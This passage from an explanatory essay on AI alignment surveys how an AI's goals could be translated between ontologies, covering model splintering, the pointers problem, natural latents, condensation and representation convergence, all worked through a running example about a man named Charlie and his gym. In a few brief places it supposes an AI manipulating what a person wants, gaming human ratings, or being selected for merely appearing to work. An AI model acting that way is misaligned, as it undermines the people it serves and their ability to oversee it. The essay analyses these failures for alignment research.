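The 0.6 could be a probability. Perhaps three parks in five have bars sturdy enough to train on, in which case the AI can check a park before sending Charlie there. It could be a degree, if an hour in the park gives him 60 per cent of what he gets from a gym. It could also mean that the old concept doesn't determine whether parks count, just as no further exploration would tell de Blanc's agent whether the middle of the corridor is "really" the old second place or the old third one. Or the number could come from the fitting procedure and reflect only that people enter and leave parks and gyms in similar ways.

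An AI that maximises expected utility treats all of these alike. Suppose that, for the same effort, Charlie can have five evenings in the park or three at a fitness centre. The park scores 5 × 0.6 = 3 and the centre 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, so the AI chooses the park. If 0.6 is the degree to which parks count for Charlie, this is correct and asking him would add nothing. If 0.6 is the probability that parks count for him at all, the AI should ask. It would then choose the park for a score of 5 if he says yes, and the centre for 2.85 if he says no. The expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.85 = 4.14. Asking therefore adds 1.14, which is more than the 0.95 from an evening at the centre. De Blanc's procedure produces the number but doesn't show which kind it is.

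### When the features of a gym come apart

Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when a concept stops having a clear meaning in a new model. In his formal version, a model consists of features, the environments it applies to and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. When an AI moves to a better model, it has to rewrite its reward function in terms of the new features so that the old cases keep their rewards. If several natural rewritings do this but assign different rewards to new cases, the reward function has splintered.

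Suppose that every gym in Charlie's town has equipment and charges a membership fee, and that no other place in town does either. Let E be 1 for a place with equipment and M be 1 for a place with a fee, and let each be 0 otherwise. The AI can rewrite "gym" as wE + (1 − w)M with any weight w from 0 to 1, and every version gives the right answer for every place in town. The versions disagree when Charlie travels and finds a free park with exercise bars, which scores w, or a club that has sold its equipment but still charges its members, which scores 1 − w. If w is 0.6, the park scores 0.6 and the club 0.4, but those scores might come from a weight that nobody chose. If Charlie never came across such a park or club, the versions would continue to agree and the concept would not have splintered.

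Armstrong proposes that an AI should notice when its model of the world changes in this way, and then ask people or act cautiously. AIXI would notice nothing special when quantum physics replaced classical physics, because it constantly shifts probability from one program to another. He also thinks it is enough to extend the concept of "gym" sensibly each time the model changes, without defining it for every possible universe.

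Extending a concept step by step can hide a choice between definitions, however. Suppose the AI records only equipment while it tours other towns, and concludes that a gym is a place with equipment. When it later starts to record fees as well, that rule carries over without ambiguity. It would have to return to the examples from Charlie's own town to find that fees fit them equally well. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to compare each new model directly with the original examples. This won't help if neither model records the feature that mattered to Charlie.

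Failures that nobody notices are probably the worst ones. Pärnpuu reproduces Armstrong's 2011 ranking of what could happen to an AI's utility function when its ontology changes. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the AI ended up with a goal it couldn't influence, and as maximal if the change added a lot of noise to the goal, because people would struggle to detect that.

### Ghosts, depression and other things without counterparts

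The difficulty of translating a concept also depends on the kind of concept. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems of very different difficulty. Heat is an easy case because a bridge law, a rule linking a term in one theory to a term in another, connects it to the motion of molecules. Pain is harder because different physical states can produce it in a person and in a chimpanzee. Gyms are hard for a similar reason, since a cellar full of weights and a hall full of treadmills may share no physical property that other rooms lack. Some goals refer to things that don't exist, as when someone who has no sister asks a machine to find their sister.

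Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why such cases are hard for the whole view to handle. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe they are happy. An accurate model of the world contains no ghosts, so an AI with such a model has nothing to make happy.

Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner, which shows that the difficulty doesn't come from human irrationality. Even an ideal reasoner's values are about latent variables, which are things it infers from raw sensory data, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The reasoner cares about the true state of these things, including the happiness of people it will never meet. The pointers problem is to say what these variables correspond to in the world, or in another model of it, and what "correspond" means.

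To avoid the problem, an AI might ask people to rank possible worlds from pictures. But they would rank a world low only if the pictures showed what was wrong with it, so the AI could learn that they object to news of a genocide rather than to the genocide itself. If it asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the effects with their own limited models. Wentworth sums up the choice as "Rock and a hard place", because an AI that uses the person's model predicts badly, while a better model may not define the things the person values.

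He does not think every concept is like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one reveals something about the others, so even an alien would have reason to group them. In his later work on natural latents, he looks for conditions under which a variable representing such a pattern translates from one model to another.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found that readers were taking several problems for one. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) he separates them, and Charlie's case can illustrate each:

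| Problem | How it would arise with Charlie |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | Charlie can't examine every possible week, and it is unclear what it would mean to judge them better than he can |
| Compressed pointer | The builders can't list all his values, so they need a short instruction that leads the AI to learn them |
| Identifiability | Even unlimited records of what he does fit several different sets of values |
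| Ontology mismatch | The AI knows exactly what he values, but its model contains no gyms |
| Wireheading and manipulation | The AI finds it easier to change what Charlie wants than to provide it |

Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about the problem of amplified values. A perfect translation would solve only the mismatch, because an AI could translate "gym" without error and still persuade Charlie to prefer the sofa.

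Demski's example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model these phenomena in detail but have no variable for depression, while the people it is helping can think of depression only as a hidden condition. The AI should be able to help them better than they can help themselves. It shouldn't aim to convince them that depression is cured, and it would help them poorly if it used their cruder model.

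Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that even the most faithful translation may be bad, and that the AI should recognise when it is rather than act on it anyway. He would judge the AI's model by whether the people it helps have good reason to believe that its estimates track what they care about, perhaps more closely than their own estimates do. Most of us would trust a psychiatrist in this way if their new theory of depression had led to better treatments. This standard allows an AI to know more than the people it helps, but it depends on how well they judge which models to trust, and an AI that is wrong about depression could look as impressive to them as the psychiatrist does.

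When a human concept has no counterpart in the AI's model, the harm depends on how much else depends on that concept. In Demski's version of the ghost example, people justify honesty, diligence and loyalty to their families by what their ancestors' ghosts would like. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values without the explanation, drop them, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway, and they might not trust their first reaction. A commenter replied that most people's values don't depend on ghosts, and that someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. This seems right for ghosts, but it is less reassuring about concepts such as "person", because many values depend on them.

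### Looking for Charlie's goal inside the AI's model

An AI that predicts people well may already represent what they want. If so, its builders could look for the goal inside its model instead of translating it themselves. They would at least have a model to search. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also proves that one can extract this model from the agent's choices, though it doesn't show that the model contains people or gyms.

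*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which came out of a training programme under Wentworth, describes how such a search might work. The builders train a world-model purely to predict. A program called the Agentometer searches it for parts that behave like agents, and another program picks out the operator, the person the AI is supposed to serve. A third, the Utiliscope, infers the operator's utility function from how the model predicts the operator would behave, including in situations that have never arisen. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted results score highly on that function.

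The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that the operator seems good at satisfying. Let K be the number of bits needed to write a utility function down. Let g measure how well the operator does by it, so that a random way of behaving has a probability of 2^−g of doing at least as well. In one version, a candidate's weight is 2^−K × 2^g. With invented figures for Charlie, this gives:

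| Candidate goal | K | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at a gym | 20 | 10 | 2^−10 |
| Stay on the sofa | 15 | 2 | 2^−13 |
| Do exactly what Charlie did last year | 60 | 30 | 2^−30 |

Training is eight times as probable a goal as the sofa because Charlie is much better at achieving it, even though its description is longer. The goal that fits his behaviour perfectly is the least probable because its description is so long. The method can therefore treat a missed evening as a lapse instead of adding an exception to his goals.

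But K depends on the terms the AI's model uses to describe the world. Suppose the model lists buildings by address, so that "be at 14 Mill Street" takes only 12 bits. If Charlie's gym is at that address and g is again 10, this goal has a weight of 2^−2 and is 256 times as probable as training. The proposal itself warns that a model with an ontology very different from ours might lead the Utiliscope to strange utility functions. The search avoids translating the goal by hand, but its answer still depends on how the AI's model divides up the world.

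Other objections in the post concern the search itself. The Agentometer might find chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which all have simpler goals than people. People might not resemble maximisers of any utility function they would endorse. It is also unclear, even in principle, how to identify the separate computations inside a neural network, which one of the post's writers came to see as the main difficulty in implementing the idea. They had tested the inference only on a very small example. Steiner replied that the method would not model people the way they want to be modelled.

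*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) makes a similar suggestion, arguing that anything that models another agent should have a concept of what that agent values. But people may be too confused to have definite values. In that case, the AI might at least have a concept of moral philosophy, or of whatever people do to work out their values, and could help them finish doing so. The builders might also train an AI to answer questions about its own model. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is the subject of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

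### Translating through what people believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, approach the translation through the feedback that people give. They define a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a whole course of events ξ and says how strongly each feature ω is present in it. The person likes each feature to some degree R(ω), and the value of the events is the sum

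G(ξ) = Σω λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

People don't observe λ, so their feedback depends on the features they believe are present. In one experiment that Lang and Forré cite, evaluators watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball. An AI that assumed the evaluators were rewarding what the hand actually did would learn to hold it there. If the AI knew that they believed the hand was grasping the ball, it could credit the marks to grasping.

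Even if an AI knows a person's beliefs, it may not be able to recover their values. Suppose Charlie rates his evenings, cares only about training and company, and gives 0 to an evening with neither. If a friend has come along every time he trained and he always gave those evenings 5, then R(training) + R(company) = 5, and the AI can't tell how much of the 5 comes from each. If he then gives 4 to an evening when he trained alone, training must be worth 4 and company 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about the observed cases span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

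Nobody has a list of the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when another set of features, such as those inside an AI, could stand in for them. They answer that it can if some linear map from the AI's features to the person's agrees with what the person believes about each observation. In a linear map, each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features.

The re-coded version of the toy world shows how demanding this condition is. Let t be the re-coded variable, which is 1 when Charlie is inside or it is raining but not both, and let r be 1 when it rains. Then Charlie is inside when t + r − 2tr equals 1. No weighted sum of t and r gives this answer in all four cases. Unless the product tr was also one of its features, the AI would lack a linear translation of "inside" even though it predicted perfectly. Lang and Forré hope that foundation models, large models trained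 on broad data, have features that allow a linear translation. They point to interpretability research that maps the internal activity of language models linearly onto features that people can understand, and leave the experiments to future work.

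## The view that good predictors converge on human concepts

Lang and Forré's linear translation works only if the AI's model already has features close to human ones. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such features. If the world's structure favours the concept of a gym, an AI will develop that concept on its own.

### What matters on the other side of town

The argument starts from the claim that few of a thing's details make a difference elsewhere. Wentworth's example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is a tree. The exact positions of its molecules affect everything around it, but the random motion of the air masks those effects before they reach an observer. Similarly, a butterfly may change the path of a hurricane, but a forecaster can't use this without knowing what all the other butterflies are doing. In Wentworth's sense, an abstraction keeps the information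 that is relevant far away and drops the rest. It is natural if it stays much the same under different definitions of "far away".

A gym contains more detail than any computer could store, but only a few facts matter on the other side of town: the car park fills up at six, the shop next door sells a lot of protein bars, and Charlie will be out at seven and tired by ten. Someone who knows that the building is a gym can predict most of this. A learner with limited memory that has to predict traffic, sales and Charlie's evenings would do well to work out this one fact and use it for all three. A predictor that could track every particle wouldn't need this fact, but no real system has anything like that capacity.

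In 2020, Wentworth cited neural networks in which researchers had found a single neuron, or a single direction in the network's internal activity, that responded to trees, though nobody had designed the networks to represent trees that way. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add that babies learn words from a handful of examples. In the toy world of ten yes/no facts, each labelled example rules out half of the remaining labelings, so ten examples would still leave 2^1,014 of them. A child who learns a word that quickly must have had only a few candidate meanings in mind. This is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words, but similar brains could explain the shared concepts as well as the structure of the world does.

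### Why Wentworth put alignment by default at ten per cent

Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He compared people's values to the branching pattern of a tree, since a good summary of a person would include their values just as a good summary of a tree would include its branching pattern.

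He then asked whether a system could learn to act on those values without any special technique. Suppose builders first train a predictor, then use Charlie's ratings of his evenings to train a second system that has access to it. The second system could predict the ratings fairly well by using the predictor's existing model of what Charlie wants. It could instead learn what produces the ratings, as with Steiner's "like" button. Wentworth hoped the ratings would be good enough to point to Charlie's wants but too noisy to reveal how he produces them. He warned that it might be impossible to meet both conditions.

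He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance, assuming that the predictor did represent human values simply. Multiplying by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, and he put the whole path at about 10 per cent. He roughly halved that for the long term, when the AI would have to align its own successors. He thought the most likely failure was that people would keep whichever systems seemed to work, and so select for systems that were good at appearing to work.

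Wentworth later distinguished people's values from the things they value. He gave at least an 85 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true and covers those things, but he was less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions. Gyms are among the things people value, so "gym" is one of the easier cases for his view.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

Natural latents make the idea of a summary precise. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict two parts of the world, X1 and X2, such as what happens in a building on Monday and on Friday. Their predictions are identical, but they may explain X1 and X2 with different latent variables, ΛA and ΛB. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that ΛA can be computed from ΛB, whatever ΛB is.

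They define two conditions that a latent variable Λ can meet:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X1 tells us nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0, where H(Y | Z) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that remain when we know Z.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting them, because it can be measured from any fair-sized portion of the gas and, given the temperature, the details of one portion provide almost no information about those of another portion some distance away.

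The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation, so that each fully explains what the two days have in common. Then

Every ΛB that Bob might use fully determines ΛA (H(ΛA | ΛB) = 0) if and only if X1 and X2 each fully determine ΛA on their own (H(ΛA | X1) = H(ΛA | X2) = 0).

In words, Alice's variable is sure to be computable from Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent.

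Redundancy is necessary because Bob is free to use X1 itself as his latent variable. Mediation then holds trivially, since anyone who knows X1 has nothing more to learn about it from X2. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her variable must be computable from X2 as well.

To see why redundancy is sufficient, suppose Alice computes her variable once from Monday and once from Friday. The two results always agree. But given the value of Bob's variable, Monday and Friday are independent, and so are the two results. Two results that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

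Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. If mediation fails by ε1 bits and redundancy by ε2 bits, Bob's variable leaves at most ε1 + 2ε2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Friday. Given this bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch alone also gives a fairly good estimate of the bias, because the share of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 0.015. Monday might show 0.59 and Friday 0.61. Anyone who wants to explain why the two days look alike needs a quantity close to the bias, even if they call it something else.

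Neither batch reveals the bias exactly. If we round the bias to the nearest tenth, either batch gives 0.6 about 999 times in 1,000, so redundancy nearly holds. But mediation gets worse, because someone who knows only that the bias lies between 0.55 and 0.65 should still expect a high share of heads on Friday after a high share on Monday. If all biases in that range are equally likely, the two batches still have about two thirds of a bit of information in common. A finer label improves mediation but weakens redundancy, so an approximate natural latent is a compromise between the two.

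Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and ask only whether heads or tails came up more often. Friday's flips leave an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Monday's answer, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

### Does "gym" meet the conditions?

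Suppose X1 and X2 are Monday and Friday in a building on Charlie's street. Anyone who watched for an hour on either day could tell it was a gym, so "gym" does well on redundancy. It does worse on mediation. Suppose half of all gyms are expensive and have new machines, and the other half are cheap and have old ones. Someone who knows only that the building is a gym can still learn from Monday's machines what Friday's will be like, so the label "gym" is missing one bit of shared information that "expensive gym" would include. But the two days also share the music, the opening hours and the regulars, so the natural latent is probably closer to "this particular gym" than to "gym".

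This matters less than it might seem, because the argument that redundancy is sufficient doesn't require Alice's variable to satisfy mediation. If Charlie's label can be recovered from each day alone, and the AI's variables explain everything the two days have in common, those variables determine whether the building is a gym.

But a variable can determine whether a building is a gym without representing "gym" separately. Bob's latent variable could be a complete recording of Monday, which settles the question although no part of it stands for "gym". Likewise, the re-coded toy world kept every fact about Charlie but spread each one over two variables. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple or that anyone could find it. Wentworth and Lorell do argue informally that a predictor with a bottleneck somewhere inside it should tend to represent the natural latent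 separately. Their reason is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines the natural latent, which makes the natural latent the smallest such variable.

Redundancy also fails in the earlier problem cases. Whether a hotel room with a rowing machine counts as a gym for Charlie depends on him, so you can't determine it from the room alone, whether you look on Monday or on Friday.

The hypothesis also requires the world to contain repeated patterns. If the ten facts of the toy world are independent of one another, the only natural latent is a constant, and a learner would have no reason to prefer "training at the gym" to any other labeling. The real world has far more repetition than this, and gyms in particular resemble one another.

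### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of concepts, called condensation, has a similar aim but allows for many concepts at once. Demski explains it in a review, also called *Condensation* (2025), by comparing a mind to an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

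Suppose the answers to questions A and B take ten pages each, and six of those pages would be the same. The number of pages that the clerk fetches depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Only A asked | Only B asked | Both asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate notebooks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One notebook for everything | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A shared notebook of six pages and two of four | 10 | 10 | 14 |

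The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor. The shared notebook represents a concept because it holds what the two answers have in common. Condensation is perfect when the clerk never fetches more than is needed for the answers.

Eisenstat proved that two people who condense the same answers perfectly will have matching concepts, meaning that each of one person's notebooks, together with the more widely tagged ones above it, can be computed from the other person's counterparts. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, in which one notebook has every tag and each of the others has only one. They also give a layered example with 36 data points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation of these points has variables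 for each group's centre, each cluster's centre and the shape that all the clusters share.

A layered world-model suits gyms well. One layer could hold what all gyms have in common, and another could hold each gym's own prices and music. The concept "gym" would then no longer have to explain everything that stays the same at one gym from one day to another.

The result depends on the questions, however. An insurer's clerk who answers questions about fire and injury might have a notebook on premises with heavy equipment, but none that matches what Charlie means by a gym. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, and would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics still picks out one correct set of concepts once someone has fixed the questions. Condensation therefore gives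 an AI a reason to share Charlie's concepts to the extent that it has to answer the questions he asks.

The theory has other limits. Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even as an approximation, and Demski notes that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a problem with concepts of similar size. To separate a tree from one of its branches, one should be able to recover the tree's overall shape from observations that exclude the branch. That works for a twig but not for a branch that makes up half the tree. He also describes a random walk that two people can divide up in different but equally reasonable ways. Each variable in one person's model then depends on a few variables in the other's, with no one-to-one match. His worked example of near-perfect condensation involves biased dice, and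 he says the theory needs less artificial examples.

### Too many concepts, or too little effort to find them

Steiner raised two objections to the hypothesis in December 2022. One is that there may be too many natural abstractions. People have several vocabularies for describing one another, and more than one of them includes something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, the others probably are too, and there might even be a continuum of them.

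"Gym" could mean a business that sells memberships, a room with equipment, or wherever Charlie trains. A good predictor might well have all three concepts, and forty trips to one address fit each of them. The structure of the world would then have reduced an astronomical number of labelings to a handful, but the builders would still have to choose among them. A few well-chosen examples can settle the choice for "gym", but it is harder for "what Charlie wants", because people disagree about the right answer.

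A published answer to Steiner is that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it, with efficient algorithms counting for more, and an AI would mostly use the most natural one in each cluster. But the same answer includes a guess that the most natural concept of human values would be a compact summary of the values we would want an AI to pursue, rather than the values themselves. A commenter replied that this sounded like the problem the answer was supposed to solve. The commenter has a point, since the most natural concept of a gym might be the one in the business register.

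Steiner's other objection, in *Take 5* (2022), is that once a neural network finds one way to solve a problem, it earns no extra reward for finding a second, so training does little to push it toward another. If Charlie's phone always connects to the same wireless network when he works out, a predictor might rely on that signal and never develop a concept of gyms. Which shortcut it finds could depend on its random starting state. Builders can encourage exploration, but a network that finds a better method may lose the earlier one.

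A network can't skip a concept that its task strictly requires, because it would make noticeable errors without it. Steiner doubts that many human concepts are required in this way. He suspects that "discrete object" might be, but not "human values". "Gym" seems to lie somewhere between them. A reply to his post proposed a middle position, that natural abstractions are the ones that systems shaped by local trial and error converge on. This would take laziness into account from the start, but experiments would have to determine whether "gym" is such a concept. Steiner suggests building AIs that explore more in a controlled way, making their search more like a person's, or using information about people during training. The last is closest to his view of where human concepts should come from.

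### Different senses and different goals

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that two systems share an abstraction almost entirely because the systems are alike. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will have a concept of blue. He makes similar points about systems in different surroundings or with different amounts of memory.

Harwood's best example shows how goals could affect which concepts a system develops. A game uses a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white, and a player can flip them one at a time. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle sixteen. Both have to keep their programs short. Harwood expects the first system to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and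 the second to develop "edge" and "middle", although both see the same grid in the same way.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that different senses wouldn't stop sufficiently capable systems from converging. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they found the concept useful once their science was advanced enough. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided that those goals required general abilities, which the pixel game doesn't require.

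Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same grid. To predict the pixels, each would then have to predict the other, and so would need the other's concepts. This reply suits Charlie's case well, because people build gyms, pay for them and drive to them, which gives anyone who wants to predict a town a reason to track them. It also changes the reason for convergence. The AI would learn "gym" because people already use the concept, and it would learn Charlie's own version only if its task depended on predicting Charlie closely.

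Harwood asked which abstractions would survive any change of senses, limits and goals. Commenters suggested the counting numbers, which are a good candidate but very different from a concept such as "gym".

### What the mathematics assumes

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated two claims that readers had tended to confuse. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that Wentworth's mathematics of redundant information correctly describes them. Evidence that networks resemble each other could support the first claim without supporting the second.

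Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorems held only for infinitely large systems, that several key claims lacked proofs, and that there had been few experiments. Wentworth largely agreed, and admitted that he had overstated one claim. The 2025 theorems for natural latents answer part of this criticism, because they cover finite systems and allow for error. The three had also pointed out that the results didn't describe how a mind encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. A theorem that guarantees only that a translation exists doesn't specify the encoding.

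The critics had objected that Wentworth's definitions give different abstractions depending on how someone first divides the world into parts. Wentworth replied that the world comes with a preferred division because things mostly affect their neighbours, so it would be odd to use variables that mix information from five distant patches of space. Requiring local variables would exclude something like the re-coded toy world. The critics answered that physicists describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which mixes information from the whole cloud. The later theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. That assumption seems modest for two days in one building, but bigger for a person and an AI with very different senses.

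### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell support their case with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. A network represents each input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they process images or text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the original test as measuring whether different models place the same items close together.

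One such measure compares nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model represents 1,000 photographs and a language model represents their captions. For a photograph of a gym, we list the ten nearest photographs in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model, then count how many of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list. By chance, the count would average about 0.1. If it averaged 3 over all the photographs, there would be considerable overlap in which things the two models represent as alike.

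Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the similarity scores between them. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks get when items are paired at random. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still had similar nearest neighbours for each item, but the distances to those neighbours no longer matched. For example, two networks might both place a gym next to a swimming pool and a dance studio, but one might place the pool much closer and the other the studio. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

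Later work has reopened the question of overall convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for deeper networks even by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for this can itself make the trend disappear. They also point out that overlap between neighbours is among the weaker kinds of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis claims a very strong kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in scale. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is therefore fairly good, but nobody has settled whether the rest converges.

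Most of these tests used models of still images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether training for consistent prediction also makes representations converge in models that predict the effects of actions. Such models are closer to what Steiner means by a native ontology.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects, on more philosophical grounds, that some of the measured alignment may reflect chance correlations rather than a shared picture of reality. This draws on an old puzzle about how to tell what something represents. If part of a network responds both to gyms and to hotel rooms with large mirrors, it might represent gyms and sometimes mistake a hotel room for one, or it might correctly represent "gym or mirrored room". Similarity scores can't distinguish these two possibilities. The paper suggests looking at how the network uses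 the representation in its tasks, much as someone might learn what Charlie means by "gym" by watching where he goes.

Networks could also resemble one another without resembling people. They already have a lot in common, including training methods and photographs that people chose to take, so Harwood would expect them to converge whatever the world was like. Two networks could agree that the hotel room is a gym and both be wrong about Charlie. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* therefore treats similarity to people as a separate question. If brains share the representation on which networks supposedly converge, whatever brings networks closer to one another should also bring them closer to recorded brain activity.

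## The view that the person's own model must be inferred along with the goal

People plan with a simplified picture of the world, which may leave out things an AI can see. If the AI assumes they share its picture, it will sometimes mistake ignorance for preference. Someone who walks past a free gym to pay for an expensive one may like expensive gyms, or may never have noticed the free one. On the view behind Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, an AI therefore has to infer both what a person wants and the model of the world they were using when they wanted it.

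This view overlaps with Steiner's, because the AI again needs the person's model as well as its own. But here the AI must infer the person's model from evidence, along with the goal. It can then translate the goal into its own model and plan with that model.

### Two unknowns instead of one

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, considered having an AI learn a utility function written in its own ontology. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by default, she noted, because it doesn't distinguish the AI's ontology from the person's. She found this psychologically implausible, since people act on the world as they see it. If someone gets a calculation wrong because they don't know about quantum physics, an AI that assumes they know the physics it knows must conclude that they wanted the wrong answer or made an error. To predict such errors, it would need a theory of what the person believes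 about physics, so it would have to model their ontology anyway.

Taylor preferred to have the AI learn a utility function "expressed in the human ontology". In her sketch, an ontology has the same parts as one of de Blanc's models, together with the probability of each starting state. The AI begins with a probability for every combination of ontology and utility function. It also has a behaviour model, which gives the probability that a person with a certain ontology and utility function would act in a certain way, and which allows for mistakes. If M is the person's model of the world, U their utility function and B their observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

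P(M, U | B) = P(B | M, U) · P(M, U) / P(B)

To find the probability of a goal, the AI adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it:

P(U | B) = Σ_M P(M, U | B)

An AI that assumes people share its ontology includes only one M in this sum.

### A footbridge missing from the map

Suppose Charlie walks the long way to the gym although a footbridge would be quicker. He may dislike bridges, or his mental map may not include this one. Suppose the probability that his map lacks the bridge is 0.3 and, independently, the probability that he dislikes bridges is 0.05. If either is true, he takes the long way with probability 0.9. Otherwise he takes it with probability 0.1, perhaps because he wants the exercise.

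An AI that assumes he knows about the bridge calculates

P(dislikes bridges | long way) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

An AI that allows for a gap in his map first works out the probability that at least one of the two explanations is true, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335. It then calculates

P(dislikes bridges | long way) = 0.045 / (0.335 × 0.9 + 0.665 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.368 ≈ 12%

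It also gives a probability of 73 per cent that his map lacks the bridge.

More data makes the difference larger. If Charlie takes the long way three times, the AI that assumes he knows about the bridge becomes 97 per cent sure that he dislikes bridges. The other AI's estimate rises to 15 per cent and stays there however often he makes the trip, because not knowing about the bridge would explain the trips equally well. To learn more, it has to change the situation, for example by showing Charlie the bridge after his first trip. If he then crosses it, the probability that he dislikes bridges falls below 2 per cent, and if he still goes the long way, it rises to 56 per cent.

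The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the AI had thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that Charlie's map lacked the bridge, it would have put his dislike at 30 per cent after one trip, almost the same as an AI that ignored the possibility. Including the correct model of a person in the calculation helps very little if the AI thinks that model is very unlikely. Taylor listed this as a problem with her own sketch, because without a good theory of human thinking, the AI may give the true human ontology a very low probability, or none at all.

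### Planning for someone who is mistaken

Taylor described three ways for an AI to use what it has inferred. It could imitate Charlie and send him the long way. It could look for the best plan according to Charlie's model, which might find a quicker road but never the footbridge. Or it could translate his utility function into its own model and send him over the footbridge.

The last of these makes full use of the AI's knowledge, but Taylor was pessimistic about it. The translation would have to handle abstract concepts such as a person's autonomy, which may be of little use for prediction. It would also have to be right about almost every possible course of events, because an AI that searches for the highest score could settle on the one terrible outcome that was wrongly translated as good.

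Even a perfect translation doesn't settle how an AI should treat a person's false beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the AI knows he hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake, and most people would be glad to have such a mistake corrected. A harder case is someone who likes smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

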